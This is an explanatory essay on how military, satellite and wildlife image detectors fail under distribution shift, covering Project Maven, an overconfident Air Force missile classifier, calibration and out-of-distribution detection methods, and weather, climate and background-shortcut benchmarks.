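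Collecting enough data is a further obstacle. *The AI that transformed American warfare* reports that a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. At 30 frames a second, a drone records that many in less than six minutes, but almost all of them would show the same few objects from nearly the same angle. It takes longer to find enough different vehicles, in different light and from different directions. Sometimes nobody has kept the recordings. When the team tried to build a detector for submarines, it found that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission.

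Corrections made with the "train AI" button will tend to contain many false alarms and few missed objects, because a palm tree labelled "person" is easier to notice than a person with no box, especially for an analyst who has come to rely on the boxes. Retraining on these corrections could make the display much less annoying but leave recall almost unchanged, unless someone also searches the video for what the algorithm missed.

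Conditions also keep changing after the first successful update. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the 18th Airborne Corps' work with Maven, describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather shifted. The algorithm still worked, and the soldiers quickly improved it with the developers. Probasco gives no figures for the decline or the recovery. The soldiers noticed the problem because they were already watching the output closely and knew what it had looked like before.

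One alternative to constant retraining is to keep a separate algorithm for each region. Floyd expected this in 2018 and wanted operators to be able to choose the one that suited their mission. But a regional detector still has to work in winter, and someone has to recognise when the desert version is no longer the right one. There can also be too many algorithms to choose from. In 2021–22, Maven's staff cut a collection of more than 1,500 down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

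*Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026) recounts how Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven, argued from the need for field data that the military had to use AI in combat before it was ready or reliable. He saw this as the only way to improve it and to teach a new generation of troops to trust and handle it. His argument has some merit, because no amount of Middle Eastern video would have shown the team what Somalia looked like, and the operators' complaints about flickering boxes were useful information that an offline accuracy test could easily have missed.

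The argument is much weaker as a reason to skip testing. The team could have recorded video in Somalia and tried the algorithm on it without putting boxes on a live feed. Early failures can also destroy the trust Cukor wanted to build, as they did when the operators disconnected the software. Retraining always comes after the first failures. In Ukraine, those failures came at the start of the invasion, when Manson thinks suitable algorithms would have mattered most.

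### Accuracy in 2026

Officials now describe Maven's progress mostly in terms of speed. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of the project, told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding large language models had raised it to 5,000. US Central Command says that AI has cut some processes from days or hours to seconds. These claims are about how quickly the military can act on a detection, and they could be true even if the system missed many targets in snow.

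Public evidence on error rates is scarce. *The AI that transformed American warfare* reports that long after its introduction in Ukraine, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed. At that rate, it would produce 4,000 false detections over an area 20 kilometres by 20. If that area held 100 tanks and Maven found 90 of them, about 2% of its detections would be real tanks. Maven could still help an analyst if checking 4,090 detections is faster than searching 400 square kilometres of images, but it would be unsafe to let a weapon act on the detections alone.

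The newest test of Maven's approach is at sea. In 2023 the US began a large effort to collect pictures of Chinese ships and train detectors on them, to prepare for a possible war over Taiwan. Unlike in Ukraine, the data is being collected before any fighting starts. The team later showed General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that an algorithm could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Such a demonstration shows that the detector can succeed but gives little indication of how often it does. Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be", despite the enormous amount of data.

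Some of the remaining problems come from the cameras. On a drone boat with a single lens, a drop of spray can make the algorithm lose track of a ship. A person watching the same feed would also lose sight of the ship, but would probably expect it to reappear in about the same place. Adding lenses might help more than further training. Manson also told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the autonomous drones that the US is developing for a possible war with China, partly because the algorithms were difficult to install on so many different machines. She doesn't say how much of the failure was due to recognition itself.

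### Striped trucks

In Ukraine, the Russian army has tried to create a distribution shift. As Ukraine stepped up its use of AI-assisted drones against Russian supply vehicles in 2026, vehicles began to appear with bold, zebra-like stripes. The drones are part of Ukraine's own campaign, so the stripes don't test Maven, but they rely on the same weakness that the snow exposed.

Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin's Radionavigation Laboratory, says in the laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution", because they no longer look like the images the classifier trained on. Unlike ordinary camouflage, stripes may well make a truck easier for people to see, and they can work only if the software depends on colours or outlines that the paint disrupts.

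Humphreys expects any particular pattern to work only briefly. The Ukrainians would need to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and the Russians could then change the paint, forcing them to retrain it again. Repainting a truck may take less work than collecting and labelling thousands of pictures of it, which would give the Russians an advantage at first. But few civilian trucks have zebra stripes, so a retrained classifier could learn to use them as a sign that a vehicle is Russian.

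All of this is expert expectation. Humphreys gives no detection rates for striped and plain vehicles, and the fact that Russia keeps painting its trucks doesn't show that the paint works, since armies also adopt cheap measures that only might work. A fair test would be to fly the same drone, with the same software, over the same trucks before and after painting. It would also have to include thermal cameras, which may show little difference because a painted truck's engine still gives off heat.

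## An Air Force target detector that was confident and wrong

A confidence threshold, such as the one Project Maven's operators could set, is useful only if the software's confidence matches how often it is right. In December 2021 a US Air Force general described a test of an experimental program for recognising missiles. The program was right about 25% of the time on images from a new angle, while its confidence implied that it was right 90% of the time.

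### The test and the meaning of the 90%

The public account comes from Major General Daniel Simpson, the Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, quoted in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (listed in the 13 December news digest of Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ukraine defense*, 2021). Simpson said the program first received one sensor's views of a single surface-to-surface missile, seen at an angle. When it then received a second sensor's views of several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

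The 90% is the program's estimate of its own accuracy on images that it mostly got wrong, not its score in an earlier test, as the headline could suggest. Simpson said, "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". Defense One reports only that the program did well when conditions were perfect, and gives no score for the oblique images. We therefore know roughly how overconfident the program was, but not how far its accuracy fell. The drop would be 70 points if it had scored 95% on the oblique images, but only 35 if it had scored 60%.

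The report also leaves out the program's name, the type of sensor, the number of images and the definition of "accurate". The test may have been small. If the program got 3 of 12 missiles right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 5% to 57%. Even the top of that range is well below 90%, so a test that small would still show overconfidence.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test can't show how much the angle mattered. The number of missiles alone could produce a low score. If each new image showed four missiles and the program could report only one per image, it would find 25% of them even if every report was correct. Its 90% confidence would then have been reasonable, which doesn't fit Simpson's account. He called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

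Retellings have changed some details. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* describes the target as a surface-to-air missile and mislabels the 90% a "confidence interval", which is a statistical range. A later article in Air Force Times describes the 25% as occurring "in real conditions", although Simpson described a test with two sensors, not use in the field. Unlike the Predator story, this one has a named speaker and an original report, so readers can correct the errors.

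### Why a change of viewing angle matters

Someone who has seen a missile launcher from the side can usually recognise it from above, because people know roughly what its three-dimensional shape is. An ordinary image classifier learns patterns of pixels, and a change of angle can replace most of those patterns. Suppose a launcher is 3 metres high and 3 metres wide, and a distant camera faces its long side. If the camera's line of sight is at an angle θ from the vertical, the launcher's side appears 3 sin θ metres tall in the image and its top appears 3 cos θ metres tall. At 60°, the side makes up 63% of the launcher's image. At 10°, it makes up 15%, so the wheels and the missile's profile have almost vanished.

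Weir, Lindenbaum and colleagues (2019), in *SpaceNet MVOI*, measured how viewing angle affects programs that find buildings in satellite images. They used 27 views of the same 665 square kilometres around Atlanta, all taken by a satellite within five minutes, so the buildings, weather and sunlight hardly differed. They trained the same kind of network on different ranges of angles and scored each version by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

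| Training views | F1 on near-overhead views (up to 25° from vertical) | F1 on very oblique views (40° or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Near-overhead | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Very oblique | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| All angles | 0.62 | 0.22 |

Like the Air Force program, the network trained on very oblique views was tested on images taken from a different angle. It scored 0.13 on near-overhead images, while a network trained on such images scored 0.59. Near-overhead images were easier than oblique ones, so their difficulty does not explain the low score. Training on all angles removed most of the problem.

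The researchers had also rotated, flipped, zoomed and brightened the training images at random, a common way to make a network less sensitive to such changes. These edits don't change the angle from which a photograph was taken. An oblique photograph rotated by 90 degrees still shows the side of a building and no more of its roof.

Oblique satellite images are also coarser, which could itself explain the low scores. To check, Weir and colleagues reduced every image to the coarsest resolution in the set and retrained the all-angles network. Its average score fell only from 0.43 to 0.41. This makes resolution an unlikely explanation, though they report the check only for the all-angles network, not for networks trained at some angles and tested at others.

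Results for buildings may exaggerate how much an oblique view would affect missile detection. The labels mark where each building meets the ground, but in an oblique image a tall building appears to lean away from that spot, and the network has to learn the offset. A missile on a launcher is much lower, so it would appear to lean less.

Networks can also do worse on views that are easier for a person. The 2025 paper *Leveraging Geometric Priors for Unaligned Scene Change Detection* tested networks that compare two pictures of a place and mark what has changed. Those trained only on pairs from well-separated viewpoints did much worse when the viewpoints were closer together or identical.

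The obvious remedy is to train on images of missiles from every angle, but such images are hard to get. Defense One points out that developers of driverless cars can photograph more pedestrians and streetlights as needed, but nobody can photograph a Chinese or Russian missile up close from every side. Armed forces may have many overhead images but few from other angles, because those angles were not useful on the battlefield. Weir and colleagues found a similar gap in public sets of overhead images, which almost always showed each place from a single, nearly vertical view. They knew of only one other commercial collection with as many angles as theirs.

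Developers increasingly fill such gaps with synthetic images generated from real data. They can render a three-dimensional model of a launcher from any angle, but the rendered images have their own distribution. If the shadows or textures are slightly wrong, a network can learn those errors, so developers still need some real overhead images to test it on.

### Calibration and the 65-point gap

In a perfectly calibrated system, stated confidence and accuracy agree exactly:

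P(correct, given stated confidence p) = p

for every value of p. Take 100 detections that the software states at 90% confidence. If it is well calibrated, about 90 are right. At the Air Force program's accuracy, 25 are right, a gap of 65 percentage points. An operator who expects 10 mistakes gets 75, and a threshold of 80% confidence lets all of them through.

A real system's confidence varies from one prediction to the next, so researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence. They find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE. In the example, every detection falls into one bin, so the ECE is 0.65.

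A low ECE does not make a system useful. If the program had assigned 25% confidence to each of the 100 detections, its ECE would have been zero. The operator would have benefited from knowing not to trust the detections, but would not have known which 25 were right.

### How a network produces its confidence

A typical classifier calculates a score f_k(x) for each class k and turns the scores into confidences with the softmax function:

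confidence in class k = exp(f_k(x)) / [exp(f_1(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x))]

where K is the number of classes. Suppose the classes are "missile" and "no missile", with scores of 2.2 and 0. Since exp(2.2) is about 9 and exp(0) is 1, the confidence in "missile" is 9/10, or 90%. Scores of 10.2 and 8 also give 90%, because only the difference matters.

This formula doesn't measure whether the image resembles the training images. During training, the network gives large weights to features that reliably mark missiles in those images, such as a long bright edge. If a pipe or the edge of a roof produces the same feature in an overhead image, both the missile score and the confidence rise. This could explain the Air Force result, though no one has published an analysis of what that program learned.

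In networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common family, the confidence can even approach 100% as the input moves away from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) contains what appears to be the first proof. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit is either on or off. While the same units stay on, every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The on-off patterns divide the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides.

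Now multiply every number in an input x by a factor α and let α grow. The input moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and return to it later, and since there are finitely many, it must eventually enter a region where it stays for good. From there on, the score of class k is

f_k(αx) = α (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are fixed for that region. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead of the others, and its lead grows in proportion to α. If the lead is 2α + 0.2, the confidence is 90% at α = 1, 99.8% at α = 3 and 99.996% at α = 5. The proof needs only a mild condition, that no two classes have identical v_k in a region, and it covers almost every direction.

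The theorem establishes that this kind of network has no built-in tendency to become less confident when the input is strange. It does not directly explain the Air Force program's 90%, because pixel values have a maximum, so an image cannot be brightened indefinitely, and an overhead photograph is no brighter than an oblique one.

Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on ordinary images. They trained a network on ten classes of animals and vehicles. Its average confidence was 94.9% on new images of those classes and 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of them. For the house numbers, it should have given each class about 10%.

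They then trained the network to spread its confidence evenly on images of random noise, including noise adjusted to provoke high confidence. Its confidence dropped to 26.3% on house numbers but stayed at 76.4% on a different collection of everyday objects, which looked more like the training images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, a 2023 paper, proves that adding an extra class can prevent the runaway confidence in the theorem. Unfamiliar images close to the training data, as overhead views of missiles may be, are still harder to handle.

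### Calibration after the data change

Temperature scaling is the most common way to correct confidence after training. Engineers divide every score by a number T, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of labelled images. With T = 2, the lead of 2.2 in the missile example becomes 1.1 and the confidence drops from 90% to 75%, but the classifier still picks the same class. If engineers choose T using oblique images, it corrects the overconfidence on those images, but they have no reason to expect it to suit overhead ones.

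Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested temperature scaling and other methods on images, text and advertising data. They distorted the photographs in 16 ways, each at five strengths. With every method, accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion increased, and good calibration on in-distribution data usually did not carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling worked for small shifts but fell behind other methods as the shifts grew. On the advertising data, it did worse than no correction by one standard measure.

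Ensembles, which average the confidences of several networks that start from different random parameters, did best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit. The networks often disagree on an unfamiliar image, which lowers the average. But networks trained on the same images can also share a shortcut feature, and then they make the same mistake with equal confidence.

Results from 2025 are somewhat better. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a change of medical scanner. Models that started from a large pretrained network were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembles of them did best. Several newer methods designed for distribution shift had no clear advantage over simple ones. Improving calibration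 under shift often worsened it on familiar data.

Some papers do report gains from new training methods. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports an ECE of 2.36% on shifted images of tissue samples, and *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports lower errors than most rival methods at every level of artificial distortion. These are the designers' own comparisons, and a user has to choose a method before seeing the new conditions. *MVC-Bench* (2026), which ranked calibration methods for medical models on familiar data and again on data from elsewhere, suggests that this choice is hard. The first ranking did not significantly predict the second in any of its 30 comparisons.

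The recent work closest to the Air Force case concerns satellite and aerial images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on top of each of 16 image encoders, most of them large pretrained networks. Accuracy averaged 84% on clear images, 34% under artificial cloud of medium severity, and 15% under the heaviest cloud. The loss is not all brittleness, because a person can't see through solid cloud either. But a person would admit to not knowing, whereas nearly all the models became more overconfident as the cloud thickened.

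Temperature scaling, which the researchers had fitted on clear images, did not help. Under medium cloud, ECE went from 0.400 to 0.403 for the encoders trained on satellite and aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those trained on everyday photographs. Replacing the small classifier with one that represents uncertainty directly roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

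These results don't contradict the benefit of pretraining found by Roschewitz and colleagues, who compared pretrained models with models trained from scratch and adjusted the whole network for each task. Lehmann and colleagues left the encoders unchanged and mostly compared pretrained ones with each other. Neither study changed the viewing angle of overhead images, so the calibration error after a change like the Air Force's is still unmeasured.

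### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

If confidence can't be trusted on unfamiliar images, the system could try to recognise those images and pass them to a person. This approach, called out-of-distribution detection, has three steps.

First, the system scores how unfamiliar each input is. The simplest method treats low softmax confidence as unfamiliarity, which fails when the network is confidently wrong. The energy score uses the overall level of the class scores, which softmax discards. For two classes with scores f_1 and f_2, the pairs (2.2, 0) and (10.2, 8) both give 90% confidence, but log[exp(f_1) + exp(f_2)] is about 2.3 for the first pair and 10.3 for the second. A lower value counts as less familiar. Other methods compare the network's internal description of the image with those of training images.

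Second, the engineers set a threshold, often so that 95% of familiar images pass and the other 5% go to a person unnecessarily. A stricter threshold catches more unfamiliar images but also sends more familiar ones to a person.

Third, the system acts on images that pass and sends the rest to an analyst. In the Air Force test, an ideal detector of unfamiliar angles would have sent every overhead image to the analyst, which would have been safe but would have left the analyst to examine all of them without the program's help.

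Benchmarks show how far current methods are from this ideal. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) gives results for unfamiliar images under covariate shift. With the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar images, the softmax method passed 85% of the unfamiliar ones, and the energy score passed 80%. When comparing a random unfamiliar image with a random familiar one, the softmax method rated the unfamiliar image as less familiar 63% of the time and the energy score did so 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

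The main objection is that a detector that works on one kind of novelty may miss another. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 methods and found that a method could be reliable on unfamiliar images close to the training data and unreliable on other kinds, or the reverse. A classifier's accuracy or calibration on familiar data did not reliably predict how well unfamiliar images would be detected. Engineers who tune a detector on snow scenes therefore can't assume that it will detect a new camera angle. Small shifts are especially hard to detect. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) found that methods added after training were close to guessing on small covariate shifts and reached about 74 to 76% on larger ones.

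Researchers also disagree about what an out-of-distribution detector should flag. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes tests of "full-spectrum" detection, in which the system should flag only new kinds of object and still classify familiar ones under changed conditions. By that standard, it should accept an image of a missile seen from above. That makes sense if the classifier can cope with the new angle, but if the classifier is right only 25% of the time, the system should flag the image.

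A more direct aim is to hand over the images the classifier is likely to get wrong. Lehmann and colleagues tried this by setting aside the 10% of images with the lowest confidence, but the gain in accuracy on the rest shrank to nothing as the distortion increased. The Air Force figures show why this can happen. If all 100 detections have the same 90% confidence, the software can only choose which 10 to set aside at random. On average, 22.5 of the other 90 are right, so accuracy stays at 25%.

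Other methods estimate a model's accuracy on a batch of unlabelled images instead of judging each image separately. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten of these methods on 1,444 trained models and found that they worked for some shifts, such as artificial distortions, but not for all real ones.

Labelling a few of the new images is more dependable. A program that is 90% accurate should get about 18 out of 20 right, and has less than one chance in 100,000 of getting 10 or fewer. At 25% accuracy, it would get about 5. Labelling twenty separate missiles in the overhead images would have been enough to expose the Air Force program's overconfidence, though far too few to retrain it.

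The aircraft's position and the camera's direction determine the viewing angle, so detecting an unfamiliar angle does not require a learned detector. A simple rule could send an analyst every image taken from an angle outside the training range. Such rules work only for conditions that the instruments record, and would miss a change such as new paint on the missiles.

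## Aerial and wildlife detectors in new climates, weather and terrain

When Project Maven's detectors moved into jungle or snow, the objects, cameras and terrain all changed together, and the published figures don't isolate the effect of each. Researchers can control more of these conditions with simulated or public images. The experiments most similar to moving a detector from desert to the Arctic vary the weather over a simulated city and the climate zone in satellite photographs.

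### Weather over a simulated city

Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, built the MDS-A dataset with AirSim, an open-source simulator for drones and cars. A simulated drone photographed a city from directly above while the researchers varied the amount of dust, fog, rain, snow and falling maple leaves. They made six training sets of 1,000 images each. One had no weather effects, and in each of the others one effect was heavy and the rest were light. They trained the same type of detector on each set to find pedestrians, vehicles, "nature" and "construction".

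They tested each detector on 100 new images with the same weather as its training set, and on three mixed sets of 1,000 images in which several kinds of weather could be heavy at once. The table gives the detectors' F1 scores.

| Heavy weather in training | Same weather | Mixed set 1 | Mixed set 2 | Mixed set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Snow | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
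| Dust | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Maple leaves | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Rain | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Fog | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Every detector did worse in mixed weather. Some of this loss may not be brittleness, because heavy weather also hides objects from people, and the researchers did not test people on the same images. Comparing the detectors with each other avoids this problem. On mixed set 2, the clear-weather detector scored 0.15 and the other five scored 0.31 or 0.32. The images therefore contained enough information for a score of 0.32, and the clear-weather detector scored lower because of its training.

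The kind of weather that was heavy in training mattered much less. The dust detector matched the snow detector on two of the mixed sets and was slightly worse on the third. The dust images also contained a little snow, so these results may not mean that training in dust alone prepares a detector for snow. Ngu and colleagues report no result for the dust detector on the snow images alone, although their data would allow that test. All the images show a simulated city, so the terrain also stayed the same.

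The researchers then tried to filter out errors by discarding detections that broke simple learned rules, for example that a box around a pedestrian should not overlap a box around a vehicle. On mixed set 2, this raised the clear-weather detector's precision from 0.16 to 0.54 and lowered its recall from 0.14 to 0.13. For every 100 real objects, the number of false boxes fell from about 74 to about 11. An analyst would find the filtered display much easier to use, but it would still miss 87 of the 100 objects, because discarding detections can't recover missed ones.

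### Satellite images from three climate zones

In *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery* (2025), Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli tested detectors across climate zones. They used the Köppen climate classification to sort a public collection of satellite photographs into tropical, dry and temperate zones. They kept only the 16 object classes that were common enough in all three, so that every detector would be tested only on classes it had been trained on. They then trained six detector designs on each zone separately and tested every detector on all three.

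They scored the detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. For each class, this averages the detector's precision over different levels of recall as the confidence threshold falls. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box closely enough, and the score averages over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%. The loss from a change of zone is

performance drop = 100 × (mAP_in − mAP_out) / mAP_in

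where mAP_in is the score of a detector trained on the test zone and mAP_out is the average score of the detectors trained on the other two zones. Both scores use the same test images, so the drop doesn't simply reflect one zone being harder than another.

| Test zone | Faster R-CNN, trained on this zone | Faster R-CNN, trained on another zone | Grounding DINO, trained on this zone | Grounding DINO, trained on another zone |
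|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical | 7.2 | 3.9 | 12.9 | 7.5 |
| Dry | 7.5 | 6.0 | 10.8 | 10.0 |
| Temperate | 7.7 | 3.4 | 13.1 | 7.1 |

Faster R-CNN is an older design, and Grounding DINO is a newer one that can also search for objects using a written description. The drop across all six designs was 36–49% in the tropical zone, 41–56% in the temperate zone and only 7–25% in the dry zone.

The dry zone may be harder for detectors trained elsewhere than it appears. Its training set had 43,272 labelled objects, compared with 117,265 for the tropical zone and 124,717 for the temperate zone. The smaller training set could have lowered the dry-zone detector's score on its own zone, making the drop for detectors from other zones look small.

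These figures are also only indirect evidence of how a detector would perform if moved from desert to Arctic. They average over two training zones, so they don't isolate detectors trained only on dry places, and the benchmark has no cold or polar zone. The highest score in the table is 13.1 out of 100, so these detectors were weak by this strict measure even before the zone changed.

When Al-Emadi and colleagues tested detectors trained on the tropical zone in the dry zone, the detectors' main error was giving objects the wrong class. Grounding DINO's next most important error was reporting objects where there was only background, while Faster R-CNN's was missing real objects. Mistaking a truck for a bus may do little harm if an operator only needs to know where vehicles are.

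The drops were larger for detectors trained to find damaged and undamaged buildings after floods. On images of floods in the United States, Faster R-CNN scored 25.5 when trained on American floods and 1.8 when trained on Indian ones. For Grounding DINO, the scores were 31.3 and 10.8. But the Indian training set was smaller, and detectors trained on it scored no more than 7.0 on Indian test images, so some of the loss may come from poor training data rather than the change of country.

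### Simulated and real snow

Earlier work on snow mostly concerned cars and everyday photographs. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) added 15 artificial distortions to photographs, including snow, fog, blur and noise, at five strengths each. It then divided a detector's average score on the distorted images by its score on the originals.

Faster R-CNN kept 60% of its original score on a collection of fairly simple photographs, 50% on a more varied one and 33% on street scenes with many small objects. In the study's example of added snow, a person could still see the objects clearly, so a detector that misses them is brittle. The street-scene result suggests that aerial detectors may also do badly, because vehicles in aerial images are often small, although the three collections differ in other ways too.

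Real weather lowered scores less. Faster R-CNN trained on driving scenes in clear weather scored 27.8 on new clear scenes, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow, which was 85% of its clear-weather score. A version trained on daytime scenes dropped further, from 30.0 by day to 21.5 at night. The researchers caution that the weather was often mild and that many of the "rainy" pictures showed only wet roads.

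For *Nordic Vehicle Dataset (NVD)*, Mokayed, Sozos and colleagues (2023) collected 22 drone videos in northern Sweden, filmed from 120 to 250 metres up, with up to 15 centimetres of snow. They trained detectors on some of the videos and tested them on others. YOLOv8s, a common detector, found only 22% of the cars, and 66% of its boxes were right. After the researchers added random variations to the training images, it found 35% of the cars, and 77% of its boxes were right.

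These detectors did badly in snow even though their training images included it. Mokayed and colleagues note that snowy cars in low light are hard even for people to spot from the air. Distribution shift may explain some of the errors, because the test videos also differed from the training videos in altitude and cloud cover. But if a drone trained in the desert failed in the Arctic, its desert training would not necessarily be the main cause.

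Unlabelled video can improve detection in adverse weather. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Vehicle Detection under Adverse Weather Conditions with Contrastive Learning*, used the Swedish dataset's unlabelled flights to train an extra network. They made two copies of each image with different colours or blur, then trained the network to produce similar outputs for the same patch in both copies and different outputs for different patches. Combining this network with a newer detector raised average precision at the 50% overlap requirement from 61.3 to 70.2.

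A stricter division of the data kept the training, validation and test videos separate, and the ordinary detector then scored only 46.6. The old test set had two videos and the new one had only one of them, so the score may be lower just because that video was harder.

### Removing the background

A low score in a new place doesn't show which part of the image caused the errors. To investigate, researchers can remove or replace the background and measure how far accuracy falls. If the network relies on the object, accuracy should hardly change.

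MSTAR is a collection of radar images of military vehicles, released in the late 1990s by the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the standard test, networks trained on images taken at an angle of 17° below the horizontal score about 99% on images taken at 15°. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which removing the background cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%. Hiding the vehicle and leaving the background cut it to 27%. Guessing among the standard test's ten classes would give about 10%, so the ground around the vehicle must have helped to identify it.

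Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, trace this to MSTAR's limited imaging conditions. Each class of vehicle has a characteristic background that looks much the same in the training and test sets, so a model can use the background as a shortcut and still pass the held-out test. This is the mechanism in the old tank story, documented in real images of military vehicles, though researchers found it by analysing a dataset rather than through a failure in the field.

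To measure the background's contribution, these researchers used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. With two contributors, the background's value is

½ [f − f(neither)] + ½ [f(both) − f(vehicle)]

where f is a score for how well the network classifies an image containing only those parts. The formula averages what the background adds on its own and what it adds when the vehicle is already there.

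If f is accuracy and guessing gives 10%, the percentages above give the background ½(27 − 10) + ½(98 − 33) = 41 points and the vehicle ½(33 − 10) + ½(98 − 27) = 47 points. The background accounts for about 47% of the 88 points above guessing. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) reports background shares of up to 56% for the networks it compares, and calls the measure a rough estimate.

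Removing the background can overstate how much a network relies on it, because a vehicle surrounded by blank pixels looks unlike anything in the training set, and this alone could cause errors. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* also cites an accuracy of 97.2% on images showing only the vehicle, far above the 33% in the other study. Most likely, the researchers had trained that network on vehicle-only images. If so, the vehicle contains nearly all the information a network needs, but a network trained on whole images may not learn to use it.

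Swapping backgrounds is a fairer test than deleting them. Researchers can paste each vehicle onto a background from an image of the same class, and then onto one from an image of a different class. Both versions contain the same kind of editing marks, so a difference in accuracy should come mainly from the association between background and class.

### Camera traps and the "transferability crisis"

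A camera trap is a fixed camera that photographs animals as they pass. It takes many pictures of the same trees and rocks, so a random split puts the same background in both the training and test sets. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona split the pictures by location instead. Their classifiers did much worse at new locations than at familiar ones.

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026), in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, argue that this problem is now widespread. They cite a network trained on more than 3 million camera-trap images from 18 studies across the United States. It was about 97% accurate on images from its training domain but as little as 36% accurate on other datasets from the same region. Training on many images from many sites therefore does not guarantee accuracy at a new one. They give only the lowest figure for the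 other datasets, so the network's typical accuracy on them is unclear.

According to O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, a benchmark score predicts performance in use only if the test images vary in the same ways as the images the system will process. A wild animal can appear in so many combinations of distance, angle, background and other species that no test set can cover them all. They conclude that most and perhaps all current measures of transferability are severely misleading outside tightly constrained tasks, and that the only true evaluation uses data from the intended deployment. In the University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren't as smart as we think*, Murray adds that a failing system may still seem "very confident in its conclusions", as the Air Force's missile detector did.

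Their advice to test locally is sound, but their general claim is too broad. A test set doesn't need to cover every combination of conditions if many of the differences don't affect the network. Benchmarks designed around a distribution shift can also be informative. In the satellite study, Grounding DINO scored highest in all three climate zones, whether it had trained on that zone or another. Someone choosing a detector for a fourth zone would have good reason to try it first, but would still need local images to measure its accuracy.

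### Training for an unseen place

Domain generalisation means training a system on one or more environments so that it works in another from which the engineers have no data. Domain adaptation is easier because the engineers have at least some unlabelled images from the new environment, but it can still reduce accuracy. *Domain adaptation in small-scale and heterogeneous biological datasets* (2024) describes an attempt to adapt a network from product photographs to real-world images. This lowered the network's accuracy on the real-world images by 10% because the lighting, angles and backgrounds were too different.

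Training on data from several environments can expose shortcuts. If tanks stand on sand in one environment and on roads in another, the background no longer reliably predicts the class. Some methods explicitly look for patterns that hold across environments. One is invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues tested on their coloured digits. It looks for features that let the same final classification rule work best in every training environment.

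If engineers have only one environment, they can create artificial variety. Michaelis and colleagues did this with style transfer, which gives a photograph the texture of a painting:

1. Take a labelled training photograph and choose a painting at random.
2. Use a neural network to convert both pictures into grids of numbers, called channels. Each channel records where a particular kind of visual pattern appears.
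3. In each channel, adjust the photograph's numbers so that their mean μ and standard deviation σ match the painting's: x′ = σ_painting × (x − μ_photo) / σ_photo + μ_painting.
4. Use a second network to convert the adjusted channels back into an image. A car keeps its approximate shape and position but takes on the painting's colours and brushstrokes.
5. Keep the original labels and boxes, and train the detector on the original and altered images together.

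The paintings are random, so their textures can't help the detector tell a car from a person. It has to rely more on shape in the altered images, which make up half the training set.

In the heaviest simulated fog, this raised Faster R-CNN's score from 18.7 to 26.2, while its score in clear conditions barely changed, from 36.4 to 36.3. The gains in real conditions were much smaller, from 23.6 to 24.2 in snow and from 21.5 to 22.5 at night. Using only the altered images lowered the clear-weather score to 28.5.

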